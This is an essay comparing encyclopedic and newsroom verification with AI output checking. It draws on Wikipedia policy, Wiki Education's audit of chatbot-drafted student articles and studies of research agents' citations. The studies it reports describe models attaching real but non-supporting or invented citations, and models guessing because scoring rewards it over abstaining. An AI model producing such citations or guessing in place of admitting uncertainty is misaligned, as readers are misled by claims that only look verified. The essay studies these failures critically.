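# What encyclopedic and newsroom verification practice could teach AI output verification

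## What verification means in encyclopedias, newsrooms and AI systems

Verification means checking a claim against evidence. Encyclopedias and news organisations depend on it because they publish far more than any one editor could know first-hand. Over the years they have written rules about where a claim must come from and what the publisher owes the reader when a claim is wrong. Companies now offer AI assistants, chatbots that answer questions, often after searching the web, and research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. The output of both often reads like an encyclopedia entry or a news summary, and some of it is wrong. The rules editors developed for human writers might help here too, though it is not obvious which of them would work for AI output.

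### Truth, support and reliability

Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites a local history, but the local history says that construction began in 1932. An editor can ask whether the sentence is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the source is reliable. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

A source supports a sentence only if it states the claim or directly implies it. The local history does neither, because the date construction began does not establish when the bridge opened. An editor can determine this by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything else about the bridge. Wikipedia labels this problem "failed verification", meaning that the cited source exists but does not support the claim.

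Whether the sentence is true depends on how long the bridge took to build. If the work took three years, the bridge opened in 1935 and the sentence is false. If it was a small footbridge, begun in March and finished by October, the sentence is true, but the citation still doesn't support it. The editor can't tell which from the local history, so she needs another source, such as a newspaper report of the opening.

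A source's reliability depends on its record. Wikipedia editors accept a source as reliable when its publisher has a history of checking what it prints and correcting its errors. The local history may be reliable even though the article misreported it. A tourist website that copies its dates from anywhere might state that the bridge opened in 1932, which would fully support the article's sentence but give readers little reason to believe it.

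| What the cited source says | When the bridge opened | Is the sentence true? | Is it supported? | Is the source reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful local history: construction began in 1932 | 1935 | No | No | Yes |
| Careful local history: construction began in 1932 | October 1932 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Careless tourist website: opened in 1932 | 1932 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Careless tourist website: opened in 1932 | 1935 | No | Yes | No |
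| Careful newspaper that slipped: opened in 1932 | 1935 | No | Yes | Yes |

The false sentence based on the newspaper's error meets Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source. A verifiable claim therefore has support from a reliable source, but it may still be false. The policy is practical because volunteers who would never agree about the bridge can usually agree about what is written on a page.

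Some AI researchers separate the questions in a similar way. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives instructions for people who rate whether a system's answer accurately represents a source document. Raters must ignore whether the document is correct or trustworthy, which the instructions leave to a separate task. This keeps source quality from affecting the score, but it also means a system that cites only tourist websites could get a perfect score for support.

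### How agencies, volunteers and AI assistants produce text

A news agency, or wire service, gathers news and sells it to subscribers such as newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Its reporters write a story and its editors check it, and subscribers can then run it with little or no change. Agencies originally sent stories by telegraph, the "wire" in the name, and now send them electronically. The Associated Press, one of the three big international agencies, began in the mid-nineteenth century, when New York newspapers wanted to share the cost of reporting from outside their own territory, as Bauder (2026) recounts in *AP says it will offer buyouts*.

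Subscribers to a news agency share its checking as well as its reporting. An editor in Ohio who runs an agency story about a bridge in Portugal has nobody there to check it, so the editor relies on the agency. If the agency gets the year wrong, everyone who runs the story repeats the error, and the agency cannot correct their copies. Big newspaper companies now provide 10% of the Associated Press's income, Bauder reports, while technology companies have become important buyers. In 2025, Google contracted with the agency to deliver news through its Gemini chatbot.

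Wikipedia works almost the other way round. Volunteers write each article together, and on most pages a change appears at once, before anyone has reviewed it. The software keeps the earlier versions and records which account made each change, so other editors can compare versions and undo edits. Editors argue about the article on an attached talk page. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report over 66 million articles in all languages, about 7 million of them in English, and more than 600,000 users who had made an edit in the previous 30 days. In 2024 Wikipedia received an average of 5.7 edits a second. Nearly 40% of them came from bots, which are programs that do chores such as fixing links and countering vandalism. Wikipedia has long allowed bots, provided the community approves them first.

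An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce plausible continuations. Training results in a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters, rather than a collection of documents. When an assistant answers from the parameters alone, the answer has no source page that an editor could open. The assistant may still give a reference if a user asks for one, but the model generates that reference in the same way as the rest of the answer.

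The alternative is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on methods for tying a model's text to evidence and found 126 approaches that use outside documents. In 58% of these, the system retrieves documents before it writes. In 18%, it writes the answer first and then looks for sources that fit. In 20%, the user supplies the evidence, and in 4%, the model decides while writing when to search. These shares describe the research literature up to February 2025 and are a poor guide to what commercial assistants do. According to the survey, basic retrieval does not produce citations by itself, so developers have to build a mechanism for them.

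In the bridge example, it matters whether the source is found before or after the claim is written. Suppose an assistant writes from its parameters that the bridge opened in 1932, and then searches for a page to cite. A search for the bridge's name and the year could easily turn up the local history, which contains both. The citation would look exactly like that of a careful writer who had worked from the source. Human editors also do this when they add a footnote to a sentence that someone else wrote years ago.

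*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two statistical reasons why a model might supply a year when it has no good evidence for one. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from the rest of its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of naming the right year therefore scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. The argument also covers models that search the web. A Wikipedia editor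 who does not know when the bridge opened, by contrast, can leave the year out.

### What counts as a hallucination

The usual word for these errors is "hallucination", but researchers have used it to mean different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history. In machine translation research, the word meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the input document does not support, even if it is true. Once models were answering open questions without a source document, it came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong.

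Someone who studies summaries would therefore call the bridge sentence a hallucination whatever the opening date, while someone who studies question answering would call it one only if the bridge opened in a different year. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model is supplied with a text that gives Google's founding year as 2001 and answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text.

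Liu and colleagues want to end the confusion by making evaluators declare their reference. An evaluator first says what counts as the truth, whether a document, a database or the world at large, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then hallucinates if it contains at least one claim that is false by that standard. This makes the definition clearer, but it doesn't catch the bridge sentence. With the local history as the reference, the claim about the opening is "unknown" rather than false, because the book doesn't cover it. A Wikipedia editor would still tag the sentence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction closer to the editor's, in which judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination requires only the evidence that the model was supposed to use.

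For a comparison with editorial practice, it is better to limit "hallucination" to a statement or reference that an AI model produces without any basis in its sources or in fact. If a model cited a nonexistent local history for the opening of the bridge, that would be a hallucination. The original bridge sentence is a failed verification, because the book exists and contains the year, but the writer misread what happened then. A program that checks only whether cited works exist will catch the invented book but miss the misreading.

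### Before publication, in the text, and afterwards

A publisher can deal with the bridge error at three moments. Before publication, a checker can open the local history, notice the word "construction" and change the sentence. Checking takes time on every story, including those without errors.

A writer can attribute a claim by saying where it comes from, either in the sentence or in a citation. Attribution doesn't correct an error, but it gives the reader a way to find it. An editor who doubts a claim can add a warning tag. Wikipedia uses "citation needed" for a claim without a source and "failed verification" for a claim that its cited source doesn't support.

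After publication, the publisher can issue a correction, a labelled public notice of what was wrong and what is right; the Associated Press also alerts its subscribers. If a whole story is unsound, an agency can send a kill notice, which orders subscribers to withdraw it. Agencies have good reason to put most of their effort into checking before publication, because their copies are hard to recall. Wikipedia can publish first because the next editor can change the only copy that matters.

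Around these moments the two traditions have built a number of practices that an AI system might borrow:

- Every claim must be traceable to a published, reliable source.
- Someone opens the cited page and compares it with the sentence.
- Editors argue in public about which sources deserve trust.
- A second person tests a story before it goes out, if possible against an independent source, one that did not get its information from the source under test.
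- Writers, sources and checkers disclose conflicts of interest, meaning any stake that could bias them, whether or not it does.
- Corrections go to everyone who received the error.
- Nobody removes a published error without a notice.
- Outsiders with relevant expertise grade samples of the output.
- Readers who notice a mistake can report it or fix it.

### Why the comparison attracts, and where it may mislead

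Wikipedia's volunteers are mostly strangers to one another, and news agency reporters work fast and make mistakes, yet millions of people use what they write. Both traditions put safeguards around fallible authors. An AI model is another fallible contributor, and if reliability comes mostly from the safeguards, its output could become dependable well before anyone builds a model that never errs. The Associated Press already takes this approach to automatically produced content. Its principles require staff to check such content thoroughly and to identify the sources of the data.

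But those safeguards assume an author who can answer for the text. The Associated Press requires a reporter's byline on any story that uses anonymous sources, and staff who break the rules can lose their jobs. On Wikipedia, the editor who adds a claim must show that a source supports it, and the edit stays on record under that editor's account. A model has no job or standing to lose, though the company that runs it and anyone who publishes its text do. Neither of them wrote the text, and in most private conversations nobody at the company will have read it.

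The safeguards also depend on readers sharing a page. The Wikipedia article on the bridge has one current version, which thousands of people may read and any of them may correct. An assistant's answer usually has a single reader, who asked because they did not know. The next person to ask may get a different answer, so correcting the first may not help them. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

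These differences probably weaken some practices more than others, and finding out how much requires actual cases. Does a sourcing rule still protect readers when the writer can produce citations as easily as prose? Can a second model do the job of a second editor, or will it miss the same errors as the first model? Who is responsible for an error in a sentence that no person wrote? How can a correction reach someone who saw the wrong date once in a private chat and has since left?

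## Wikipedia's sourcing rule applied to AI-drafted student articles

Some of the most detailed evidence on AI text and sourcing rules comes from Wikipedia articles that university students wrote for their courses. Some students pasted in chatbot text, and staff at the organisation that supports the courses later compared it with the sources it cited. Their findings only make sense in light of Wikipedia's sourcing rule, which applies to anyone who adds a sentence.

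### What an editor owes for a sentence

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article. Editors must add an inline citation, a footnote attached to a particular statement, only for quotations, anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious statements about people who are alive or have recently died. The year a Portuguese bridge opened probably needs a footnote, but a sentence placing Portugal in Europe doesn't, because nobody is likely to doubt it.

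The burden of proof lies with the editor who adds a sentence or restores it after someone else has removed it. That editor has to cite a reliable source that "directly supports" the sentence, ideally with a page number. If the sentence says when a bridge opened, someone who doubts the date does not have to show that the bridge opened in another year. Direct support means that the information is explicitly present in the source. An editor may not take the start of construction from one book and the usual length of such projects from another, and then work out an opening date. Wikipedia calls this original research, and a separate policy forbids it.

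According to Wikipedia's essay on verifiability challenges, which the community has not formally vetted, an editor challenges a statement by expressing a good-faith concern that it is unverifiable, original research or factually wrong. The editor can do this by tagging the sentence, removing it, or explaining the concern in the short note that accompanies an edit. Complaints about neutrality, style or level of detail don't count. Once someone has challenged an unsourced sentence, editors may not restore it without an inline citation, even if they know the challenger is mistaken. One citation is enough, as long as the restoring editor sincerely considers the source acceptable.

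Once an editor has cited a source, anyone who still wants the sentence removed must name a specific problem, for example that the source is unreliable or does not support the claim. If editors disagree about support, the policy asks them to give one another the relevant quotations from the source. This works well when finding a citation takes effort, because an editor who has found one has probably looked at the source. A chatbot can supply a plausible citation without anyone having read anything, and the next editor must then do the reading to object.

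Editors who doubt a passage can tag it instead of deleting it. Besides "citation needed" and "failed verification", they can use "verification needed", which asks someone to check a source that is already cited. These tags warn readers and show other editors where work is needed. Editors may also remove the text, but the policy suggests adding a "citation needed" tag first, because some editors object to losing material before they have had time to find a source.

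The policy makes an exception for living people. Editors must immediately remove a contentious claim about a living person if it is unsourced or poorly sourced, and may not tag it or move it to the talk page instead. A tag would leave the accusation public, where it could harm the person accused, until somebody dealt with it. In a 2006 email that the policy still cites, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors to aggressively remove unsourced "I heard it somewhere" material, especially negative information about living people.

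### The quarrel over "verifiability, not truth"

The policy page used to summarize the principle as "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth", a slogan that now appears only in a footnote. It made verifiability a minimum condition. Editors could not add a statement merely because they knew it to be true, or remove a source's view merely because they disagreed with it, and a statement with a good source might still not belong in the article.

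Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth* accepts this reading and grants that the principle spares editors many quarrels. But it objects that Wikipedia has published errors simply because a reliable source published them first, and that this has misinformed readers. It recommends that editors look up a source's own sources, search for opposing accounts, and judge a source more by whether its content is correct than by its pedigree.

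They are right that sources make errors, as the newspaper did with the bridge's opening date. But their remedy requires an editor to know that the newspaper is wrong, and she will usually learn this from another source, so the remedy still depends on verifiability. Under the policy, editors already need several high-quality sources for an exceptional claim and should report disagreements between reliable sources.

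Wikipedia's editors fall well short of their own sourcing rule. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2025 more than 550,000 English Wikipedia articles contained at least one statement tagged "citation needed". That is roughly one article in thirteen, and it includes only the gaps that someone noticed. An uncited sentence doesn't necessarily break the rule, though. Even in English featured articles, which editors have chosen as the best, only about 57% of the sentences in the paper's data have a citation.

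These tags mark missing citations. When a sentence has a citation that does not support it, a reader has no reason to suspect a problem without opening the source.

### What Wiki Education found in 178 articles

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes an investigation into this fault. The organisation's programmes bring newcomers, mostly university students, to Wikipedia and account for about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, its staff spot-checked newcomers' work for AI errors, concentrating on whether the cited sources existed.

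In the first half of 2025 they noticed more and more text with features typical of chatbot output, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, then ran every new article that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles, just under 6%. None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the share rose from term to term. About half of the organisation's staff spent a month of the summer reading the flagged articles.

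They had expected invented sources, which the earlier spot checks had looked for, but found them in only 7% of the 178 flagged articles, or about a dozen. The other articles cited real, relevant publications. Yet more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they contained plausible sentences whose cited sources did not include the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

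A chatbot that writes first and finds its sources afterwards could easily produce this result. Wiki Education did not trace how each article was written, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

Cleaning up took far longer than the students had probably spent writing. Staff moved recent work back to sandboxes, practice pages outside the main encyclopedia. They cut some articles to short stubs and proposed others for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of the deletion proposals, although Wiki Education considered those articles fully hallucinated.

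From the second half of 2025, the organisation ran participants' edits through Pangram almost as they made them, and emailed those whose text it flagged. Pangram raised 1,406 alerts in that half-year. Of these, 314 (22%) concerned live articles, while most came from sandboxes and early exercises. Some were false alarms, particularly for bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose. Staff reverted flagged text in live articles, but it could return if the course instructor vouched for its accuracy and could find the specific facts in the cited sources. Many instructors who tried this came to share the staff's view of chatbot text, even where students swore they had written it themselves.

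Based on the earlier trend, Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles that term, but only 5% did.

### Asking for the passage

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update from July, describes a stricter version of the procedure. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. Participants who can do this may restore the text, and staff ask the rest not to. Staff use Pangram's result to decide which text a person should check, not as proof that AI wrote it.

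This turns a courtesy that the verifiability policy recommends in disputes into a condition of publication. It also avoids an unwinnable argument about who or what wrote the paragraph. A student who has read the source can find the passage in a few minutes, while one who pasted the paragraph from a chatbot must now read the source and will often discover that the passage isn't there.

The share of student text that Pangram flags has dropped to just above 10%, from a peak in spring 2025. (This share includes drafts and exercises, so it isn't comparable to the 5% of participants with alerts in live articles.) The drop began when the emails and training did, which suggests that they helped, but there was no comparison group of students who didn't receive them. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, and students now have access to "humanizers",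 programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. In tests on published research abstracts, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that more than 96% of humanized AI rewrites got past Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero. Some of the decline might therefore reflect students hiding their AI use rather than reducing it.

### Would human writers have done better?

The 2025 review has a serious gap as evidence about AI. It examined only student articles that the detector Pangram had flagged, with no matching set of unflagged ones for comparison. The staff also knew that every article they read had been flagged, which may have made them stricter.

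Pangram seems to work reasonably well on ordinary prose. Researchers from Princeton, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education tested it on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, and it correctly classified all of them as human. Writing that mixes human and AI text is harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of texts that had received only light AI edits, but in Wiki Education's experience it never flagged the smallest fixes made with the writing tool Grammarly. If the 178 articles included students' own drafts that a chatbot had polished, those drafts probably lowered the failure rate. The sample would have missed most humanized text, and how often citations in such text fail is unknown.

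*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest large study to a human baseline. It examined English Wikipedia biographies of 1,485 people. The researchers split each sentence into its smallest separate claims and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the claims with the cited sources. In a pilot on 160 claims, agreement between the model and the human annotators was only moderate, about the same as agreement among the annotators. Of the claims in the body of the articles, 26.5% had no support in the cited sources that the researchers could open. In the later published version, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 30%.

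These articles are presumably mostly human work, so a quarter or more of the claims in ordinary Wikipedia text may fail the test that the students' articles failed. The figure is uncertain because the study left out printed books and paywalled articles, and a sentence with two footnotes may get its support from the one the model could not access. Wikipedia writers also sometimes use a single citation at the end of a paragraph for the whole paragraph, which makes it hard to match claims with sources.

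A smaller check involved people more like the students. A researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, read 51 cited claims that editors with fewer than ten edits had added in December 2025. The researcher posted the results on Wikimedia Phabricator in early 2026, in *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*. The sources fully supported about 30% of the claims, partly supported 25%, and did not support 25%. The remaining sources were in other languages or would not open. Partial support was common because the average claim had four or five parts. For instance, a sentence about the band Soundgarden gave the year it signed with a record company, called the company a major label, and placed the band among the first in its genre to sign with one. A source can easily confirm two of these and omit the third.

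The researcher accepted that very new editors probably do worse than Wikipedia as a whole, and a volunteer found far fewer unsupported claims in another set they had assembled. It is also unclear how many of the newcomers had used a chatbot, which was easy to do by December 2025. The sample can show what newcomers' citations are like, but it is not a clean human control.

Scholarly papers offer a comparison from before chatbots. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 references to earlier work. They estimate that 16.9% misreport the source in some way and that 8.0% contain a major error, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the original had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has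 not improved since the 1980s. Rates vary widely between studies, and medical authors are not typical of Wikipedia's newcomers, but they make these errors even though they are professionals whose work usually goes through peer review.

| Text | Who compared it with the sources | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student articles that Pangram flagged (Wiki Education) | Staff | Whole articles | More than two-thirds failed verification |
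| Wikipedia biographies (Walden and colleagues) | A language model | Parts of sentences | 26.5% unsupported |
| Newcomers' additions (Wikimedia Phabricator) | One researcher | Sentences | About 25% unsupported, 25% partly supported |
| Medical papers (Baethge and Jergas) | Human raters | References to earlier work | 8.0% major errors, 16.9% errors of any kind |

The difference between two-thirds and 26.5% does not measure the effect of AI, because Wiki Education counted articles and the other studies counted much smaller units. Suppose an ordinary article has ten cited claims, each with an independent 26.5% chance of being unsupported. The chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.735¹⁰, or about 95%. If one unsupported claim were enough to fail an article, a failure rate of two-thirds would be lower than the 95% expected for ordinary articles. Wiki Education does not give the threshold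 its staff used.

Wiki Education's finding that nearly every cited sentence was unsupported in most of the flagged articles is much harder to explain away. On the same assumptions, about one ordinary article in 20,000 would have nine or more of its ten claims unsupported. The true figure for human articles must be higher, because a careless writer is likely to be careless throughout and so failures are not independent. It is still very unlikely to approach a majority of articles. The flagged articles were therefore almost certainly far worse than normal Wikipedia text, though nobody can say by how many percentage points.

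It is less certain that the chatbot caused all of this. Students who paste in an article without reading its sources might also have cited badly on their own. The cause hardly matters for deciding which articles to check first, but it matters a good deal for Wiki Education's broader conclusion that chatbots at the time could not write verifiable text for Wikipedia. The articles date from 2022 to mid-2025, and current models are considerably stronger. Wiki Education warned that its 2025 findings might not hold through 2026. A better test would mix flagged and unflagged articles from the same courses, hide the detector's results from the checkers, and count sentences.

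### The guideline of March 2026

Wikipedia's editors adopted rules without waiting for such a test. Their first guideline, dated 24 November 2025 and quoted by Willison (2025), covered only the use of language models to generate new articles "from scratch". On 20 March 2026, after months of argument, they replaced it with a much broader one. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that during those months editors faced more AI-related complaints than they could handle. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the deciding discussion and that support was overwhelming. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, was worried about AI agents as well as people with chatbots, because an agent can edit around the clock. Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several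 articles.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that such text often violates the core content policies. It has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. They may also ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after review, if the model adds no content of its own. Within a week editors had narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits", as the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows. According to the guideline, a model asked to tidy a sentence can change its meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it.

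Translation carries the same risk. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays contributors to translate articles with AI. One draft about a French noble family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu checked the page and found no mention of the family. Other translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. Editors decided to block any of the association's translators whose work failed verification again after four correct warnings for this within six months. Editors may also delete a blocked translator's text by default, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

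Under the guideline, style alone cannot justify sanctions, because some editors write like a language model. It is better to check whether the text complies with the content policies and to look at the editor's recent work. Wiki Education reached the same position after finding that tone alone was a poor guide to which text would fail.

Wikipedia's information page on large language models explains the rules but is not itself a rule. It states that editors may act against text that is certainly or almost certainly AI-generated without identifying a faulty sentence, and that whoever adds or restores such text must show that it complies with the rules. Ordinarily, when a citation is offered in good faith, the next editor has to find something specifically wrong. Dropping that requirement is reasonable if the citation is no longer a sign that anyone has read the source, though some accurate,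 properly sourced text will also be removed. The page acknowledges that the origin of a text is very often uncertain, and in those cases editors still have to compare sentences with sources.

Adair quotes David Lovett, a veteran editor who likes the spirit of the rule but finds it too lax. Other editors have objections that better citations would not resolve. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write the encyclopedia. That is a view about what Wikipedia should be, and an AI company has no particular reason to adopt it.

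### Burden of proof and tags in an AI system

An AI company could adopt this burden of proof by requiring its assistant to produce a supporting passage before showing the reader any claim likely to be challenged. Wiki Education's request for quotations offers a concrete way to do this. An ordinary text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the cited document, which would be enough to expose invented sources and quotations. A person or citation-checking software must still judge whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the source deserves trust is a separate question.

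Wiki Education's staff spent longer repairing the articles than the students had spent producing them, and a system that writes thousands of answers a minute would make that imbalance far worse. Whoever adds a claim therefore has to verify it before publication. A person who publishes AI text under their own name can do this, as a student or translator does on Wikipedia. In a private conversation, only the company that runs the assistant can do it, and the user can't be expected to supply the missing source.

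Wikipedia's tags would carry over less completely. An assistant could keep a doubtful sentence and label it, using one label for a claim that has no source and another for a claim that the system looked for in the cited page and did not find. The reader would then know the kind of doubt and could still use the claim as a lead. On Wikipedia, though, a tag also asks other editors to fix the problem, and some eventually do, although the half-million tagged articles suggest that many tags wait a long time. No other editor will see a tag in a private answer, so the person who asked has to resolve the doubt alone. A tag is too little protection when the claim is damaging and concerns a living person. The assistant should then follow Wikipedia's stricter rule and leave the claim out unless a good source directly supports it.

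## Testing whether AI citations support the claims they follow

A Wikipedia editor who suspects a failed verification opens the source and compares it with the sentence. AI researchers now make the same comparison for thousands of citations at a time, usually with a language model. Their tests check whether the source supports the claim, but not whether the source is trustworthy, which Wikipedia's rule also requires. The tests score how well citations support claims, so developers can see whether a change makes a system better or worse.

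### Citation precision and citation recall

A system can leave a claim without a supporting source, and it can attach a source that doesn't support the claim. Researchers use a separate score for each fault:

citation recall = (claims that their cited sources support) ÷ (claims that need a citation)

citation precision = (citations that support their claim) ÷ (all citations)

Suppose an assistant writes ten claims that all need a citation. It gives eight of them one link each, and five of those links support their claims. Recall is 5/10, or 50%, and precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. If the assistant dropped the three bad links, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% because only five claims would be supported. If it instead attached all eight links to every claim, two more claims might happen to be supported. Recall would then be 70%, but precision would drop to about 9% because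 only seven of the 80 links would support their claims.

Someone also has to decide which claims need a citation, as Wikipedia's editors do when they ask what a reader is likely to challenge. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses such scores to train research agents, does not require citations for introductory phrases, transitions or summaries of claims already cited. Any other factual sentence without a citation scores zero for recall. Its precision test is lenient, since a passage passes even if it supports only some of the key points. Other researchers require full support, so "citation precision" can measure different things in different papers.

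Neither score measures whether a claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026) uses a language model to grade other models' output and asks it for separate verdicts on each claim's citation and factual accuracy. The judge may use only the cited source for the citation verdict, but all available evidence for the factual verdict. It must not count a failure to fetch a page as contradiction.

This kind of testing began with human raters. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* described a statement supported by its source as "attributable to identified sources". According to *Beyond fabrication*, by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), Rashkin and colleagues showed that people could judge this reliably, and a 2023 audit of the first commercial search engines to write their own answers found that only about half of the sentences were fully supported. That result is out of date because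 companies have since replaced the models behind those products.

The measured rate of unsupported citations depends heavily on whether an audit counts whole responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit of seven models, in which between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. In the same audit, about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

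### Fourteen models and their links

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as research agents. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links, answering research questions drawn from two public collections. There were 130 questions in all, according to the paper.

A conventional program then split the reports into sentences and paired the sentences with links. A link at the end of a passage counts for every preceding sentence that has no link of its own. A paragraph about a bridge with three sentences and one link at the end therefore produces three pairs, and each pair goes through three tests:

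- **Link Works:** a program checks whether the page opens.
- **Relevant Content:** a model judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact Check:** a model judge looks on the page for the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The pair passes if the page supports them or is consistent with them, and fails if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves the judge uncertain.

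The name "Fact Check" and the paper's term for the result, "factual accuracy", are misleading because the test measures whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The score is closer to precision than to recall because the test skips any claim without a link.

For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually be reassured, often wrongly. Newer models did not always do better. The share of supported claims rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, and from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three open-source models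 produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, the separate searches and page requests that a model may make before it writes. They did this for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
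| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper describes this as an average drop of about 42%, by which it means percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22.1, for a mean of 42.0. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader could not have spotted the decline at a glance.

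### How much of this could be the judge?

Onweller and colleagues do not name the model that graded the pairs. People reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it, but the paper gives no rate of agreement.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested eight possible judges on one long report. The researchers planted errors in about 60% of the report's claims and had a person review the correct verdict for every citation. The judges caught most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all of the plainest. They were much worse at recognising citations that did support their claims, wrongly rejecting between 18% and 47% of them. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because they come from a single, deliberately hard document. Still, the judges' tendency to reject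 good citations suggests that the Fact Check scores are too low.

The scores limit how far an overly strict judge could have lowered them. The judge passed 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's pairs, so if it seldom passed bad citations, it cannot have rejected many more than 23% of that model's good ones. If it was equally strict with the other models, GPT-5.4's true rate in the main test could be as high as 62% (0.477 ÷ 0.768). The same correction gives only 22% at 150 tool calls. A strict judge could therefore explain part of the low scores but not GPT-5.4's steep decline.

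Page length is a bigger worry. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They don't mention a cut for the support test, but in their outline of the procedure, both tests use the same fetched content. If the support judge also received only the first 5,000 characters, it would have marked every claim whose evidence came later in the page as unsupported. Longer searches might turn up more long documents, and the cut would then exaggerate the decline too.

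The pairing rule probably lowers the score somewhat too. If a sentence has two links and each source supports half of it, the judge checks each link separately and can fail both. A Wikipedia editor would read the two sources together and accept the sentence.

The sample sizes are also unclear. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% cannot come from 130 reports per model, though they fit 30 or a multiple of 30. The paper does not give the number of pairs at each search depth, and a model that makes two tool calls probably cites very little. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 supported claims out of 14, and a sample that small would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The gradual decline from 10 calls to 150 is better evidence than the sudden drop from 2 to 10.

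All the researchers work for PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that built none of the models but sells advice to companies worried about AI errors. That commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test. A repeat would also need newer models, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger ones. The evidence on those models comes from other kinds of tests, described below.

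### Where research agents lose the source

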